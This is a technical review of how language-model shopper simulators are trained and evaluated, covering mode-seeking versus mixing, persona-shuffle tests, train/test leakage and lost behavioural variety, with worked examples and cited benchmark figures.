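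In *ShopMind*, Hou and colleagues describe sampling 30,000 training situations for the critic from each dataset, plus 10,000 for validation and testing, but *OPeRA* has only 28,904 actions even before filtering. They may have sampled some situations more than once. It would be useful to know whether they did, because removing the critic cut accuracy from 53.58% to 44.72% on logs from the Chinese marketplace Taobao.

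Larger datasets may settle some of these questions. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) introduces a dataset of 5,274 sessions, with screenshots, from an East Asian marketplace. It scores simulators on both their behaviour and whether they keep to the shopper's intent.

### How high could the score go?

A model can't be expected to score 100%, because a shopper looking at a jacket might reasonably read the reviews, check the sizes or go back to the results, and exact match counts only the action the shopper took as correct. Lu and colleagues point out that people also make typos and semi-random clicks that even the same person might not repeat. Chen and colleagues note that a shopper might choose differently an hour later. Neither group measured how often the same shopper would act differently, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

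The ceiling on accuracy also depends on whether the simulator is meant to predict the shopper's next action or to behave like the shopper. In the monitor example, always choosing the most common action matched more real shoppers than producing the right mix of actions. The same is true of a single shopper whose choices vary. If the shopper takes action *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the best predictor's accuracy is the largest *pᵢ*. A perfect copy of the shopper, which chooses each action with the same probability as the real person, matches the shopper only Σ*pᵢ*² of the time. With three possible actions at 50%, 30% and 20%, the best predictor is right 50% of the time and the perfect copy 38%. A real shopper who saw the same page again, with no memory of the first time, would repeat their own choice as often as the perfect copy matches it.

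Researchers could estimate how consistent shoppers are by bringing them back to saved pages some weeks later and checking how often they repeat their original actions, though memory and changed needs would affect the results. Without such an estimate, we can't tell whether a score of 41% is poor or close to the limit. A simulator that scored well above the shoppers' own consistency would predict their actions better than a perfect copy of them would, but it would probably be a less realistic shopper.

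*ShopMind*'s top three predictions included the shopper's actual next action 60.85% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than its top prediction was correct. This is consistent with many steps having several reasonable options, but an uncertain model would produce the same pattern.

Lu and colleagues suggest giving partial credit for similar actions, putting more weight on important steps such as purchases, and comparing the overall mix of actions. But partial credit might reward a simulator that misses an interesting change in a shopper's behaviour. For example, one of their shoppers searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card", and a lenient scorer might give a simulator credit for repeating the first search.

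Exact match still has one advantage over asking people whether a simulated session looks realistic. It gives no credit for a plausible action unless the real shopper did the same thing. By comparing simulated sessions with real ones step by step, Lu and colleagues found that prompted models buy too much and don't correct their searches. They think simulators may already be good enough for usability testing, where plausible overall behaviour matters most, but not for A/B tests, where a small error in the mix of actions could reverse the conclusion.

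## What does it mean for a simulator to behave like the average user?

Researchers use "average user" and similar terms for two different failures. *Customer-R1* uses the phrase for simulators that predict the most common next action. Foumani and colleagues use "average buyer" for a model that learns a single pattern of behaviour for the whole population. On a page where most people read reviews and some buy, a simulator that always takes the most common action never buys, while one that copies the whole population buys at the right overall rate but regardless of the persona it is given.

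Let *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*) be the probability that person *u* takes action *a* in situation *s*. The situation includes the current page and anything else the simulator can see, such as earlier clicks. Averaging over people gives

*p*(*a* | *s*) = Σᵤ *p*(*u* | *s*) *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*),

where *p*(*u* | *s*) is person *u*'s share of the visits to that situation. An ideal simulator of person *u* would reproduce *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*). A simulator shows average-user behaviour when its choices follow from *p*(*a* | *s*) instead, whichever person it plays. A persona *x* describes only part of a person, so the best a simulator can do with it alone is *p*(*a* | *s*, *x*), the average over everyone who fits the description.

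### Mixing and mode-seeking

Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises *cross-entropy*. For each recorded step, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the shopper's real action and charges a penalty of minus its logarithm. If the model has no information about *u* and gives action *a* the probability *q*(*a* | *s*), the average penalty is

−Σₐ *p*(*a* | *s*) log *q*(*a* | *s*).

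The training loss is lowest when the model's distribution, *q*(*a* | *s*), equals the shoppers' distribution, *p*(*a* | *s*). The loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something a shopper did, so ignoring the minority never reduces it. A model trained this way and sampled at a temperature of 1 tends towards *mixing*, in which every simulated shopper draws at random from the behaviour of all shoppers.

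With a reward for exact matches, by contrast, the best policy is to choose the single most common action every time, as in the monitor example. This is called *mode-seeking*, after the mode, the most common value in a dataset. *TMPO* (2026) draws the same contrast for image generators, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives a related proof that a model can earn the maximum reward on a problem by always producing one correct response. A model fine-tuned by cross-entropy also becomes mode-seeking if the developer sets the temperature to 0.

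Most reinforcement learning also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, which softens the effect. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to

*q*₀(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β),

where *q*₀ is the starting model and *r*(*a*) is the expected reward. Suppose the starting model matches real shoppers exactly, with 60% reading reviews and 40% buying. At β = 0.1, training raises the share of reviews to 92%, and at β = 0.02 to more than 99.99%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in small artificial models at β = 0.02. Their outputs became valid 99.6% of the time, but about 70% of the probability was in the wrong place compared with the target distribution.

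Larger rewards for difficult actions don't restore the mix either, but change which action dominates. *Customer-R1* gives a reward of 1 for a correct click on a review and 1,000 for most other correct clicks. If the reward for a correct purchase is 1,000, the expected reward for buying on this page is about 400, against 0.6 for reading reviews, so the best policy is to buy every time.

### What repeat visits reveal

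Suppose 100 shoppers each visit a results page ten times. Sixty always read reviews there and forty always buy, but the simulator cannot tell the two groups apart. The results are as follows.

| | Right about a given shopper's action | Visits with a purchase | Variance in purchases per person over ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | – | 40% | 24 |
| Mode-seeking simulator | 60% | 0% | 0 |
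| Mixing simulator | 52% | 40% | 2.4 |

The mixing simulator is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. It matches the overall share of purchases, but its simulated shoppers each make about four purchases in ten visits, while real people make either none or ten. Fewer than one in a hundred simulated shoppers would make none or ten.

The law of total variance explains the gap. If *Y* is the number of purchases and *U* is the person, then

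Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *U*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *U*]).

The first term is luck, the variation one person would show if they repeated the ten visits. The second is the difference between people's averages. The 24 for the real shoppers comes entirely from differences between people, while the 2.4 for the mixing simulator comes entirely from luck. If the simulator ran the ten visits again, different simulated shoppers would be the heavy buyers.

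Real people are less consistent than this. If person *u* buys with probability θᵤ on each of *n* independent visits, the variance is

*n* × E[θ(1 − θ)] + *n*² × Var(θ).

The variance in purchase counts due to differences between people grows with the square of the number of visits, while the variance due to chance grows only linearly. With one visit each, the real shoppers and the mixing simulator both have a variance of 0.24, so purchase counts can't distinguish them. Many tests of simulated shoppers can't detect this failure because they use one session per persona.

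The mode-seeking simulator is the more accurate of the two, but it produces a population with no buyers, so higher accuracy can mean a less realistic population. The mixing simulator can also mislead a developer. Suppose a shopping agent remembers what each shopper did last time and prepares for them to do it again. With the real shoppers, it is right on every visit after the first. With the mixing simulator, it is right 52% of the time, which is worse than an agent that assumes everyone wants reviews. A developer who trusted the simulator would therefore remove the memory, even though it works for real shoppers.

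### What each test can miss

A sensible first step is to compare a simulator with a baseline that ignores the person and predicts the average answer for everyone. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six included this baseline. Ahn and colleagues tested it on four public datasets of surveys and experiments, and it beat the language model on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

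Removing the persona shows whether predictions get worse without it, but the result depends on how the predictions are scored. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 people in the United States with digital twins built from their answers to more than 500 questions, using 164 new outcomes. Accuracy, measured by how close each twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale, was 0.748 with the full persona, 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no persona, so the 500 answers added almost nothing by that measure. The correlation between twins and people on each outcome rose more clearly, from 0.080 with no persona to 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full persona. The full persona made the model slightly better at telling people apart without bringing its answers much closer to theirs.

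Removing the persona from the prompt may not change a simulator's behaviour, even if the simulator is personalising well, because the shopping session can reveal the same information. For example, if a shopper has sorted every list by price, the simulator can tell they are thrifty without a persona. Conversely, a model trained on prompts with personas may do badly without one simply because the format is unfamiliar.

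Shuffling personas between people keeps the format the same. If accuracy drops, the predictions depend on whose persona the model has, but the model may still predict that person's answers poorly. To measure how well the model captured differences between people, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from people's answers and from the model's predictions. In Peng's data, the predictions then accounted for 4.44% of the remaining variation between people. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never exceeded 0.036%. The personas clearly carried personal information, but the predictions still left most of the differences between people unexplained.

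Shuffling may also pair a persona with a session that contradicts it, such as a retired man's persona with a search for prom dresses, and the mismatch itself could confuse the model. A persona that conveys only income could also pass the test. Swapping personas only between people of similar age, sex and income would be a stricter test.

Comparing the variance between people reveals mode-seeking immediately, and mixing if each person makes several visits. Running each persona several times helps separate stable differences from luck. The variation can still be of the wrong kind. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, matched 14,000 European survey respondents with simulated ones. On the question of whether most people can be trusted, the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers that was predictable from the personas was 1.2 times the total variation among humans.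 A developer checking only for too little variance would have missed this exaggeration.

Comparing whole distributions can show, for example, that real shoppers split into two groups while simulated ones cluster in the middle. It can't show whether the simulator puts the right people in each group, because shuffling the predictions among people leaves the distribution unchanged. Averages have the same limitation. In one experiment reported in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), changing how a choice was worded moved people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' answers by 0.94, but the correlation between individual people and their twins was 0.003.

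Looking at the distribution of each choice separately can also hide links between choices. Suchecki and Florès estimated that people's answers to 15 questions varied along the equivalent of nearly ten independent dimensions, compared with about five for the models. Simulated shoppers might similarly choose the brand, the delivery and whether to return the item all according to how thrifty they are, even though the totals for each choice match those of real customers.

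**Counting duplicate choices** means checking how many simulated shoppers buy the same product, as Sun and colleagues did in their Rufus study. It needs no data on individuals. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) used a similar count for beliefs about where guards would be deployed in a security experiment, and its fine-tuned models produced at least 200 different combinations of answers. Real shoppers also buy many of the same bestsellers, so the count has to be compared with one from humans. Noise can also produce unique choices. In the example above, two mixing shoppers make the same choice on a given visit about as often as two real ones, so they would pass this test.

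### Why the test needs new shoppers

The people in the test must be absent from the training data, or the model can use a persona just to recognise a shopper it has already seen. *OPeRA*'s benchmark has roughly ten sessions per shopper. If nine of a shopper's sessions are in the training set and the tenth is in the test, the model can learn that one particular description goes with buying cat food and leaving quickly, without learning anything about how income or habits affect shopping. Removing or shuffling the persona would then hurt its predictions badly, and the developer would conclude that the simulator personalises well. But what the model had memorised would not help it predict the behaviour of a new customer, whose persona it had never seen.

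Ahn and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. The model accounted for 7.57% of the differences between people in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 others with different participants. An ordinary GPT-4o-mini accounted for 1.50% and 1.77%, respectively. The questions also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to the new participants alone.

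Training a model on a customer's past sessions is reasonable if the shop wants to simulate that particular customer. The test sessions should then come after the training sessions, and the result applies only to customers in the training data.

### How much variation goes missing

The recent evidence comes mostly from surveys and experiments, and most of it shows that simulated answers vary less than people's. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) also reports that answers about trust in health care bunched around the middle. Ahn and colleagues found that the predictions' typical spread was 0.49 to 0.63 of the human standard deviation in three of their datasets. The exception was 0.99, for GPT-3, an old model, on four political questions.

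Newer models still vary less than people do. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks that included economic games and personality surveys. For the leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of responses was 0.53 to 0.70 times the human figure, which is about 28% to 49% of the variance. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest ratio of these models, even though it ranked first at predicting individuals. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 0.93 but ranked 18th at predicting individuals.

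Evidence on consumers is thinner and more mixed. Ahn and colleagues cite work by Moon and colleagues in which no model predicted purchase quantities better than a baseline that matched the overall human distribution. But Suchecki and Florès cite a study by Maier and colleagues of 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which models wrote free-text answers and a program converted them into ratings. The spread of those ratings was realistic, so the loss of variation can be avoided, at least for a population's stated intentions.

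Suchecki and Florès show most clearly what the models lose. Each persona contained 31 facts about a real person, including country, income and values. The researchers measured how much variation in the answers the personas could predict, on a scale where the total variation among humans is 1.

| | Predictable from the persona | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
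| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variation looks fairly realistic, but its composition is wrong. Both models tended to give the typical answer for each persona, rather than for one average European, and to exaggerate the differences between personas. They also lost most of the variety among people who fit the same description. A shop that simulated 1,000 personas this way would get only the typical member of each type.

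People's survey answers are partly noise, which might explain some of the leftover variation. Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to close the gap. Ahn and colleagues compared answers that the same people gave about four weeks apart and estimated that noise made up 39% of the variation between people. The surveys differ, but noise seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

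### Why models fall back on the typical answer

Missing information is part of the reason a simulator behaves like the average user. When Suchecki and Florès hid the three most influential facts for each question, the share of GPT-5-mini's answers that fell on the most common option rose from 45% to 55%.

But models also fail to use information they are given. Ahn and colleagues gave a simple regression the records behind the personas, plus other participants' answers to the question. The regression explained 9.00% and 15.35% of the differences between people in two datasets, while the language models explained 4.44% and 5.28%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers, but a shop with purchase logs has a similar advantage.

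Models may also give the facts in a persona the wrong weight. In answers about personal responsibility for climate change, a stated concern for nature accounted for 62% of what the persona could predict for GPT-5-mini, but only 25% for people. Country mattered more for people than for the model. For the same reason, a simulated shopper whose persona mentions the environment may buy green products far too reliably.

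Changing the training objective can also replace one failure with the other. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron partly on many different answers to the same prompt, with a spread that matched published experiments. When it simulated new experiments, its estimates of effect size were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for frontier models. Too little spread in the simulated answers inflates these effect sizes, because they are divided by the standard deviation. The prompts in this part of the training described the experiment but not the individual, so they teach the model to mix different people's answers.

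Ahn and colleagues found that, in Peng's data, fine-tuning raised the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the variation the model recovered in how particular people answer particular questions fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. Huang and colleagues got a better result by fine-tuning on more varied behavioural data. Their two models improved by 46% and 63% on distributions and by 4% and 12% on individuals. They suggest that distributions improve more because a model can match them without using any information about the person.

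Ye and colleagues blame assistant training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people judge helpful or acceptable. Comparisons of models before and after this training support their explanation. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from two versions of Qwen3-14B. The version without assistant training gave an average of 9.26 distinct kinds of answer per question, and the assistant version gave 3.58. Those questions were factual, so agreement may be desirable, but *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found the same loss of variety in continuations of Reddit conversations. *SimBench* (2025) found that models without assistant training are more accurate on questions that divide people, while assistant models are more accurate where people agree. An assistant model might therefore give a shop misleading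 results about choices on which its customers differ.

Low temperature is another cause, but raising it can make personas more alike. If one persona buys 90% of the time and another 10%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 moves them to 75% and 25%. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) notes that nobody had tested whether the extra variety from such settings reflects real differences or only noise. Suchecki and Florès partly answer this by asking GPT-5-mini the same questions three times with the same personas. The variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the personas left unexplained.

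Finally, the goal can outweigh the persona, as Foumani and colleagues found with "buy" and "browse", and so can the rest of the prompt. The *Customer-R1* prompt tells the model to consider the persona only where it fits the shopping journey, and adds "DO NOT RELY ON IT". This is a reasonable guard against a thrifty persona overriding an obvious search for a luxury gift, but it also pushes the model towards what anyone would do on that page. Developers can check for this cause by rerunning the persona-shuffle test with a neutral goal and without the warning.

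## Does a persona make the model act like one particular person?

*Customer-R1* is one of the most direct attempts to train a simulator that acts like a specific shopper. Its developers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on the *OPeRA* recordings of Amazon customers, with each customer's survey answers and interview in the prompt. When they gave the model another customer's persona, its predictions got much worse, and they concluded that it had learned to follow individuals. But the training data probably included other sessions by the same people, so the model may have used the personas mainly to identify whose session it was.

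### How *Customer-R1* learns

At each step of a recorded session, the model receives the persona, the current page and the session so far, including the reasons for earlier actions. It writes a reason for the next action and then the action, which can be a click on a named button, text for a named box, or the end of the session. If the input is too long, the program drops the oldest pages but keeps the actions and reasons. Shoppers gave only 207 reasons for the 5,856 actions in this dataset, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the missing ones, as in Lu and colleagues' study.

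The full method has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on the recorded actions comes first, followed by reinforcement learning with the reward

*R* = *w* × *match* + *format*.

Here *match* is 1 if the predicted action is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and *format* is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The weight *w* depends on how hard the developers considered the action. *w* is 2,000 for typed text, 1,000 for most clicks, 10 for choosing a product option such as a size, and 1 for clicking on a review, clicking the search button or ending the session. The model loses one point for a wrong click. The developers chose these weights to stop the model from collecting easy rewards on common actions.

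The learning method is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. For each recorded step, the model writes several predictions, and the program scores them and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes predictions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises drift from the starting model.

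Dividing by the standard deviation cancels most of the effect of the weights, because all the predictions in a group concern the same recorded step and only one weight applies. If one prediction in eight is right and the other seven are wrong clicks, the right one gets the same advantage whether the weight is 1 or 2,000. GRPO therefore favours the 1,000-point purchases much less than a method that simply maximised the average reward would. GRPO also can't reinforce an action that the model never generates. If all eight predictions are equally wrong, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that step about which action was right.

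The developers compared four versions of the model on 902 steps. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Next-action accuracy | Action type, macro-F1 | Session outcome, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 7.32 | 33.43 | 41.11 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.72 | 31.17 | 40.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 35.14 | 72.66 | 66.29 |
| Both | 39.58 | 78.50 | 79.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone more than tripled accuracy, but it didn't produce a believable shopper. The model predicted 831 clicks, four typed inputs and 67 actions that weren't among the options. It never ended a session, which the real shoppers did 40 times. Its score for session outcomes is about what a program would get by always predicting a purchase (39.7%).

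The untrained model probably almost never proposed leaving, so GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning gives rare actions some probability, and the developers credit this for the success of the version that used both methods. *Shop-R1* had the opposite problem, a collapse towards ending sessions, but exits made up more than a quarter of the actions in its test data, compared with 4% here.

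### Removing and swapping personas

The developers then took the version with both kinds of training and either removed the persona or gave the model another shopper's.

| Persona in the prompt | Next-action accuracy | Action type, macro-F1 | Session outcome, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper's own | 39.58 | 78.50 | 79.45 |
| None | 37.80 | 66.67 | 59.73 |
| Another shopper's | 28.94 | 38.88 | 48.41 |

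Without a persona, the model got only 16 fewer of 902 predictions right, but its score for session outcomes fell by almost 20 points. This is plausible, since the next click depends heavily on the page, while the decision to buy or leave may depend more on the person. But the outcome score comes from 90 sessions by 15 people, so a few shoppers with strong habits could account for much of the drop.

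The developers conclude that personas make the model act like one specific user instead of an "average user". They argue that details such as price sensitivity or brand loyalty help the model choose when the page leaves several actions open, and predict when this shopper would stop.

The shuffle test is the paper's strongest evidence, but the drop is oddly large. Compared with no persona, the right one adds less than two points of accuracy, while a wrong one lowers it by almost nine. With the wrong persona, the macro-F1 for action types is also not far above the 31% that a program would get by always answering "click". Nearly every shopper types something after clicking on a search box, so a model that faithfully imitated the wrong person should still predict many of the action types correctly. The mismatch between persona and session seems to have disrupted the model's predictions more generally.

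Personas helped next-action accuracy less when the model had less training. Removing the persona from the untrained model raised accuracy from 7.32% to 10.20%, though it lowered the outcome score from 41.11% to 35.88%. The developers suspect that a long persona is mostly noise to a model that hasn't learned to use it. After supervised fine-tuning alone, accuracy was almost the same with a persona (35.14%) as without one (35.37%).

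It is hard to tell how much personas helped the fine-tuned model predict session outcomes, because *Customer-R1* reports its outcome score with personas as 66.29% in one table and 75.85% in another. The score without personas is 60.95%, so personas added either about 5 points or about 15. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning added 13 points or fewer than 4. The two tables also give different macro-F1 scores, 72.66% and 75.28%. The model's reported accuracy, 35.14%, is the same as Lu and colleagues report for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with no persona in its input. The two teams share several members and may be describing the same run, in which case it is unclear whether the model had personas.

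The paper also describes the prompt inconsistently. According to the main text, the prompt instructs the model to follow the persona, but the published prompt warns against relying on the persona. The trained model still reacted strongly to a wrong persona, so training probably overrode the warning. The untrained model had only the prompt to guide it, so the warning may have limited any benefit from a persona.

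### Personas as name tags

The dataset has 49 shoppers, each with a different persona, so the model could have used each persona as an identifier for a shopper seen in training.

This can happen only if the training and test sets share shoppers. *Customer-R1* doesn't specify how its developers divided the data, but its test set has the same 786 clicks, 76 typed inputs and 40 exits as the one Wang and colleagues built for *OPeRA*. Wang and colleagues picked 15 shoppers at random, then 90 of those shoppers' sessions at random. Hou and colleagues, who used the same benchmark for *ShopMind*, count all 437 remaining sessions as training data. The average shopper has almost 11 sessions, so 15 typical shoppers would have about 160, and roughly 70 of those would be in the training set.

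Overlap is therefore very likely, although none of these papers confirms it. Chen and colleagues mention a "train" split with 46 complete user profiles, which is a weaker hint. With 51 shoppers in total and 15 in the test, at least ten would have to be in both splits, unless "train" is just a file name.

How Wang and colleagues separated sessions could make the problem worse. They started a new session after a long enough pause, but also whenever a shopper added something to the cart or went to check out. One evening's shopping could become three sessions, two in the training set and one in the test set.

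The results fit the name-tag explanation well. A model that had memorised which shoppers usually leave without buying would be much better at predicting session outcomes but only slightly better at choosing the next button. However, a model that used the content of the personas could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test which explanation is right by training another copy with a meaningless code, such as "shopper 17", in place of each persona. If it did equally well, the content of the personas would have added nothing. Keeping every session by the test shoppers out of training would be a stricter check, though 49 people is a small number to divide between training and testing.

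### A test with new shoppers

Hou and colleagues ran a persona-shuffle test on *OPeRA* and on logs from Taobao, where they kept the test shoppers out of the training data. Instead of checking single predictions, they let each simulator generate sessions and compared its mix of actions with the real shopper's. They measured the gap with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, this is

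JS = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*),

which is zero when the two are identical. If personas help, the divergence should rise when the simulator gets the wrong one.

| Simulator | Change after shuffling, *OPeRA* | Change after shuffling, Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted baseline | −0.44 | −0.62 |
| Fine-tuned with written reasons | −2.61 | −0.91 |
| *Customer-R1*, rerun | −1.53 | −0.94 |
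| *ShopMind* | +4.12 | +4.36 |

The wrong persona made *ShopMind* about a quarter less similar to the real shoppers. The other three simulators in the table matched the shoppers slightly better with the wrong persona than with the right one.

Hou and colleagues' rerun of *Customer-R1* is weak evidence against the original system. They limited the input to 32,768 tokens (pieces of text), and the rerun never correctly predicted a purchase on *OPeRA*, which suggests that the model had collapsed. *Customer-R1* had already reported that cutting the input from 65,000 to 40,000 tokens lowered the accuracy of its reinforcement-learning-only version from 24.72% to 18.85%.

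*ShopMind*'s result on Taobao is harder to explain as the model using personas to recognise shoppers from its training data. Its main model wasn't trained on these shoppers, and the critic that judges whether actions are realistic learned from other people's sessions. But Hou and colleagues don't explain how they wrote the Taobao users' profiles and shopping tasks. If they used the test sessions, the profiles and tasks could reveal some of the behaviour that the simulator has to reproduce.

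*ShopMind* differs from the other systems mainly in how it uses a persona. It keeps a written record of the shopper's state of mind, in which the same discount might appear as a good opportunity for a thrifty shopper or a sign of poor quality for a quality-minded one. It updates the record only when a page adds something important.

The system then rates how well each of its four candidate actions fits the shopper's profile (35% of the rating), mental state (30%) and intention (35%). If one action leads by at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system chooses it unless the critic strongly objects. Otherwise, the critic picks the most realistic action among those that fit well enough. In effect, when the persona doesn't clearly favour one action, the choice depends on typical human behaviour.

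Hou and colleagues switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed on Taobao. Removing the mental record reduced the effect of shuffling from +4.36 to +0.84 and next-action accuracy from 53.58% to 13.27%. Removing the rating for personal fit reduced accuracy only to 50.96%, but increased the divergence from individual shoppers from 18.63 to 29.16. A developer who measured only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of personalisation.

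### Which personal details help?

The idea that detailed personal data can produce a faithful copy of someone comes in large part from Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024). In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, they gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews and had it answer surveys as each person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, the copies scored 85% on *normalised accuracy*, which is the copy's accuracy divided by the real person's consistency when answering the same questions again two weeks later.

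Peng and colleagues raise two problems with that result. The interviews aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much they overlap with the survey questions. Park's team also calculated correlations across questions for each person, which can be high even if the simulated copy uses no information about that person. For example, almost everyone prefers free delivery to a surprise fee, so a copy based only on that preference will agree with nearly anybody. A shop that wants to find out who would pay more for a sharper screen needs correlations across people on the same question.

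*Twin-2K-500* (2025) provided public data for such tests. Its 2,058 American participants answered more than 500 questions in four rounds, covering demographics, personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and risk, and responses to prices. Digital twins built from these answers predicted participants' responses with 71.72% accuracy, which was 87.67% of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions again. But the study compared the twins only with random answers, not with a model that had no persona.

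Peng and colleagues added that comparison in their follow-up on the same panel. Random answers scored 0.629, the model with no persona scored 0.734, and the model with the full persona scored 0.748. The model with no persona therefore achieved about 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers.

The twins' answers were also closer to those of the same model given only 14 demographic facts (an average distance of 0.132) than to the real people's (0.252). Some of this gap is unavoidable, because human answers are noisy and two versions of one model will resemble each other. A summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well.

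This is difficult partly because even 500 answers don't reveal much about how someone will answer a new question. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard prediction program, on the same personal data plus other people's answers to each new question. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with individual answers. The twins matched an XGBoost trained on about 180 people without seeing anyone's answers to the new questions. That makes them useful when a shop has no data on a new product, but they don't closely reproduce each customer's answers.

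Personal details also didn't remove errors the twins shared. The twins failed to reproduce the *attraction effect*, in which adding a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more popular. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, so a shop that relies on them may misjudge its poorer customers most. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a related result from Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour, where adding personas to an ordinary chat model didn't improve its predictions about individuals.

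More detail can make predictions worse. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 nano's predictions of clicks on an advertisement for a jelly product with a week of real Google Ads data. The data covered five groups of people, who saw the advertisement 974,423 times and clicked 3,578 times. When the prompt didn't mention that most people ignore advertisements, the model predicted a click 97% of the time.

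With that warning and a hint that younger adults ignore advertisements more than older ones, the predictions improved greatly. The groups averaged 102 clicks a day, and the model was off by 24.9 when the persona contained only basic facts such as age, sex, income and parental status. Adding the date and a personality barely changed the error (26.1), but adding an occupation as well raised it to 37.7. Choi and colleagues suggest that the model treats extra details as reasons to be interested in the product.

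The hint about age probably did more than the personas. Without it, the error was about 154 clicks, and the two oldest groups did click far more often than the others in this campaign. Rewording the hint without changing its meaning raised the error with the basic persona from 24.9 to 35.2, nearly as much as adding the date, personality and occupation did. Choi and colleagues also compared the prompts on the same week of data they report, so the best prompt may not work as well for another product. Their results are a good reason to test whether each added detail helps, but they don't show that demographics are enough, and the researchers didn't try to predict what individuals would do.

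Basing a persona on a shopper's past behaviour looks more promising than basing it on a list of traits, though the evidence is still limited. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted shoppers' next actions with an accuracy of 9.14% without a persona, 8.83% with a persona from surveys and interviews, and 11.78% with a persona that a model had inferred from the shopper's actions. The possible leak in their Claude Opus 4.6 results applies here too.

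The test on product categories is cleaner because it kept the sessions used to build the personas separate from the test sessions. Across 27 shoppers, the inferred personas had an F1 score of 0.567, compared with 0.504 for listing the categories each person had shopped for before. But Opus 4.6 also scored 0.567 when it reasoned step by step directly from the raw logs. The personas ranked the categories somewhat better, but they cost about $79 per shopper to build. A shop that already has the logs may therefore get most of the benefit by putting them in the prompt.

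Shopping logs were much less useful for working out personality. When Opus estimated traits directly from the inferred personas, it was off by an average of 0.945 points on a five-point scale. Giving every shopper the published population average would have reduced the error to 0.836. Chen and colleagues blame stereotypes, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert.

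## Can simulated shoppers reproduce the mix of behaviour among real ones?

To predict a shop's sales, a simulation needs believable shoppers in the right proportions. Suppose a shop's visitors are either decided buyers, who buy on 40% of visits, or browsers, who buy on 1%. If one visitor in ten is a decided buyer, 4.9% of visits end in a purchase. A simulation that copied both types perfectly but used equal numbers of each would predict 20.5%.

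With more types, the overall purchase rate is

Σₖ *pₖrₖ*,

where *pₖ* is type *k*'s share of visits and *rₖ* is how often that type buys. More convincing personas improve only the *rₖ*. Li and colleagues got their least realistic electorate, in which every state voted Democratic, from the personas with the most model-written detail.

One remedy is to choose a set of personas that matches a known population. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a personality questionnaire as the personas in six existing sets. No set matched the spread of answers from a million people. They then wrote more than 160,000 personas from social media posts, kept the 70% whose answers were most under-represented relative to the human data, and sampled from those to bring the set closer to the human distribution. This corrects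 the mix of personality traits, but the set can still include too few shoppers who abandon their carts.

### Personas from Amazon shopping histories

Amazon's *PAARS* bases its personas on real customers, so a random sample of customers should give roughly the right mix of shoppers. A language model first guesses basic facts about each customer from six months of sessions and any older purchases. In response to a second prompt, it describes how the customer weighs price, reviews, brands and quality. In an illustrative example, the model infers that someone who buys hiking boots and a guide to solo travel is single, aged 30 to 45 and willing to pay more for durable gear. The persona also includes the customer's shopping history.

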